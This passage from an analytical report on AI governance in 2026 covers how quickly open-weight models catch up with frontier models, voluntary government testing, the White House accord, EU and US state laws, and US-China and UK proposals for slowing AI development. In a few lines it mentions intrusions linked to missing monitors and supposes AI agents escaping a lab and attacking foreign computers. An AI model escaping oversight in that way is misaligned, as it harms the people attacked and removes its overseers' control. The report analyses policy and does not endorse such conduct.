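| GLM-5.2 matches Claude Opus 4.6 (CAISI) | about 4 months |
| Kimi K3 compared with Mythos Preview at building exploits | over 3 months, and not yet level in July 2026 |
| Mythos-level models become widely available (forecast by Cheng and colleagues) | 7 to 13 months after Mythos Preview |

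A reasonable estimate of the delay before an open-weight model matches a frontier model is half a year for ordinary progress, and up to about a year for a jump as large as Mythos Preview. The last row is a forecast, and it covers any widely available model, open or closed. OpenAI began to release Astra on September 3, 2026, so an open-weight equivalent would arrive between January and April 2027 if the delay is four to seven months, or in September 2027 if it is a year.

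A lab's restrictions therefore control access to an ability only until open-weight models match it, after which anyone with enough hardware can use it. Withholding a new model from everybody can be worse for cybersecurity than a staged release that starts early, because defenders have less time to prepare. Suppose an open-weight model will match the new one in six months. If the lab gives defenders access at once, they have six months to find and repair flaws. If it keeps the model to itself for the first two months, they have four.

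Restrictions also keep some value after the window closes. Running a large model takes expensive chips, and a criminal who rents them leaves records. Many people who misuse AI won't bother to set up their own system when an easy one refuses. But restrictions would barely hinder a skilled group, which could do the most damage.

The delay before open-weight models catch up is much less certain for biology. AISI's estimate covers cyber tasks, and biological abilities may not spread at the same rate. Anthropic first turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. If biological abilities did spread as fast as cyber abilities, the 2025 delay of six to ten months would mean that open-weight models reached that model's level between November 2025 and March 2026. Developers who filter dangerous material out of their training data could lengthen the delay considerably, even if their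 models are just as good at everything else. But no patch protects against a pathogen, so a few extra months are worth less than in cybersecurity unless health authorities use them to prepare.

If open-weight developers follow the leaders with a roughly constant lag, a slowdown at the frontier would delay when cheap models gain a given ability, and so delay misuse everywhere. If those developers can progress by themselves, a slowdown by American labs would protect the rest of the world less and less, and only an agreement that included Chinese developers would help for long.

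### Proposals for joint action

Such an agreement would have to bind every serious competitor, or those outside it would gain an advantage. Participants would need a way to verify that the others were complying. If the problem is the speed of development, the agreement would also have to limit that speed, not just require safety audits. Most recent proposals and laws fall short on at least one of these requirements.

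| Measure | Whom it binds | How anyone could check | Speed or safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July 2026 | Nobody | Asks for tools to do this | Would make limits on speed possible |
| US testing agreements and executive order | Labs that volunteer | Government tests | Safety |
| Mandatory-review bill, blocked in the Senate | Would have bound developers under US law | Government review | Safety; speed only if reviewers could stop a release |
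| White House accord, September 2026 | Nobody by law; five labs and Nvidia signed | Outside auditors, with no duty to publish | Safety |
| California and New York laws | Large developers active in those states | Published policies and incident reports | Safety |
| EU AI Act | Developers offering models in the EU | Regulators can demand documents and access | Safety |
| US-China dialogue | Neither country's labs | No arrangement so far | Neither |
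| UK proposal, November 2026 | Countries that agree to it | Independent checks | Mainly safety |

The lab employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, goes furthest toward a slowdown but does not yet ask for one. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. It focuses on AI that speeds up AI research and addresses misuse only indirectly. The signers include junior staff as well as leaders of competing labs, among them Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

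Some of them added comments that differ on how to begin. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, head of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, thought that pacing would work only internationally and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". Both could be right, since labs could develop ways of checking one another without yet agreeing to use them.

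The difficult part of an agreement to slow down is checking that each side complies. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Inspectors could count chips and see large data centers, but the same chips can serve customers or train a more dangerous model. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the danger is in the middle range, rivals keep holding back only if they would notice a breach quickly. Better ways of detecting secret training could therefore sustain an agreement that would otherwise collapse.

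### Government testing before release

In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the US government, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. CAISI leads the evaluations. Anthropic and OpenAI signed similar agreements in 2024.

An executive order of June 2 made this a general but still voluntary system. CGTN (2026) reports that developers can give the government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) explains that the order restored part of what Trump had abolished on his first day in office, when he revoked President Biden's AI order. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that an earlier version set the period at 90 days, and that senior aides had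 to persuade Trump to sign even the 30-day version.

Thirty days is longer than most outside testers get. It is enough for automated tests and, if the government has enough computing power, for repeated attempts at long cyber tasks. It is too short for a laboratory trial with people, because the sessions alone needed eight weeks. Ninety days would also have been too short once analysis was included.

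The system puts little pressure on a lab's schedule, and the review need not delay the launch at all if the lab shares the model while still finishing its own safeguards. Government testers can check what a model does, but under a voluntary system they can't be sure the lab has given them its most capable one. If a lab uses a model only internally, there is also no release to trigger the review.

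Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told CGTN that the government should be able "to block the release" of systems that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. In practice, the government already has some of this power. It forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 ten days after the order, and it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. A lab may therefore volunteer for testing partly to avoid a sudden order later. But case-by-case orders are unpredictable, and a lab cannot count on its rivals getting the same treatment.

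A bill to make review mandatory would have dealt with that last problem inside the US, but opponents blocked it in the Senate. Garekar describes Congress as divided and inactive on AI, and thinks it is unlikely to pass major safety legislation before a serious incident. Even a mandatory review would slow companies down only if reviewers could refuse or postpone a release, and it would not cover open-weight models that foreign companies publish abroad.

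### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term he prefers to "artificial intelligence". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, name Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia as the companies. Gan describes the four layers of control that each company is supposed to have:

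1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity and biosecurity.
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties, does not require companies to publish what their auditors find, and leaves out every Chinese developer. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking or had promised some of the measures, so it would be hard to credit the accord with the outside assessments that Anthropic and OpenAI announced that autumn.

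Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up. In Gan's model, audits can reduce risk only by improving safety work, and labs use some of the improvement to go faster. Suppose audits made safety research 25% more productive. If labs kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But racing labs would raise the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 66%. Writing the four layers into law would make them binding but would not change the labs' incentive to speed up.

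Supporters argued for the accord before Gan's paper appeared. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, and that innovation includes better safety and security. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Nvidia's Jensen Huang said companies earn trust through safety, which would give them a commercial reason to welcome good audits. Amodei called the accord only "a start".

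None of this answers the point about speed, but it does identify a gap in Gan's model, which doesn't cover how well the monitoring and oversight would work. The 2026 intrusions happened because monitors were missing and internet connections that should have been closed were left open. A competent auditor could find such faults at any pace of development, and might have prevented several of the intrusions at little cost. The accord is weak here because a company can choose a lenient auditor and keep the findings private. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society told Rugaber and colleagues that only liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" would reduce the danger.

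The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan notes that this may raise antitrust concerns, because competitors are not supposed to coordinate in ways that harm customers. An agreement to slow development would raise stronger concerns. A government that wanted labs to slow down would probably have to give them legal permission to coordinate or impose the slowdown itself.

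### Laws that bind every developer

The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Developers of the most powerful models, including open-weight ones, must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents and access to a model, order a company to withdraw it from the European market, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. For Anthropic, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion at its sales rate in the third quarter of 2026.

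The EU's AI Act comes closest to a rule for all competitors, though a company can avoid it by not offering its model in Europe, and anyone can still download an open-weight model from elsewhere. The Act doesn't limit how fast labs can move, but it can affect their speed indirectly, because a lab that has to finish an evaluation before launch doesn't fall behind rivals that must do the same.

California's law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report the most serious incidents. New York has a similar law. Both turn voluntary promises into legal duties, but a lab still writes its own framework and can lower its standards by publishing a new one. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue that quarter. The law's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue,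 so a smaller Chinese developer could release a very capable open-weight model without being subject to them. Neither state's law limits how quickly a company develops or releases models.

### What the US and China have agreed

During Xi's visit to Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House's description of the agreement nearly matches the one in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), but uses the term "super intelligence". China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

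Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using it. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. An alert could still be very useful if, for example, AI agents escaped from an American lab and attacked Chinese computers, because China might otherwise think the attack was deliberate.

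US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the US and China also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This could narrow one gap by giving Chinese developers better tests of their safeguards and showing the US how those developers test their models. The dialogue contains no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

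When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But Bessent said afterward that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement would be hard to verify, and it doesn't address criminals or the pace of the labs.

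Xi's position is convenient for China. A shared limit on the pace of AI development would hurt a country that is behind less than it would hurt the leader, and China can talk about safety without having to accept a limit while the US refuses to negotiate one. Xi may also mean what he says, since Chinese hospitals and factories are as exposed to misuse of AI as American ones. If the US offered a limit that inspectors could check, China's response would reveal more about its intentions than further speeches would. Trump has shown no interest in making such an offer, and said in September, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

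Britain has tried to bring in more countries. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office published his call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

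The G20 includes both the US and China, so a compact could in principle cover the countries where nearly all frontier developers are based. Common disclosure rules would also help the labs judge whether their rivals are being careful. Anthropic's and OpenAI's conditional policies already require them to make that judgment, but they have very little information to base it on. The proposal sets no limit on speed, though a strict reading of human control could rule out the fastest kind of automated AI research. Burnham would still have to persuade Trump, who had rejected global rules eleven days earlier.
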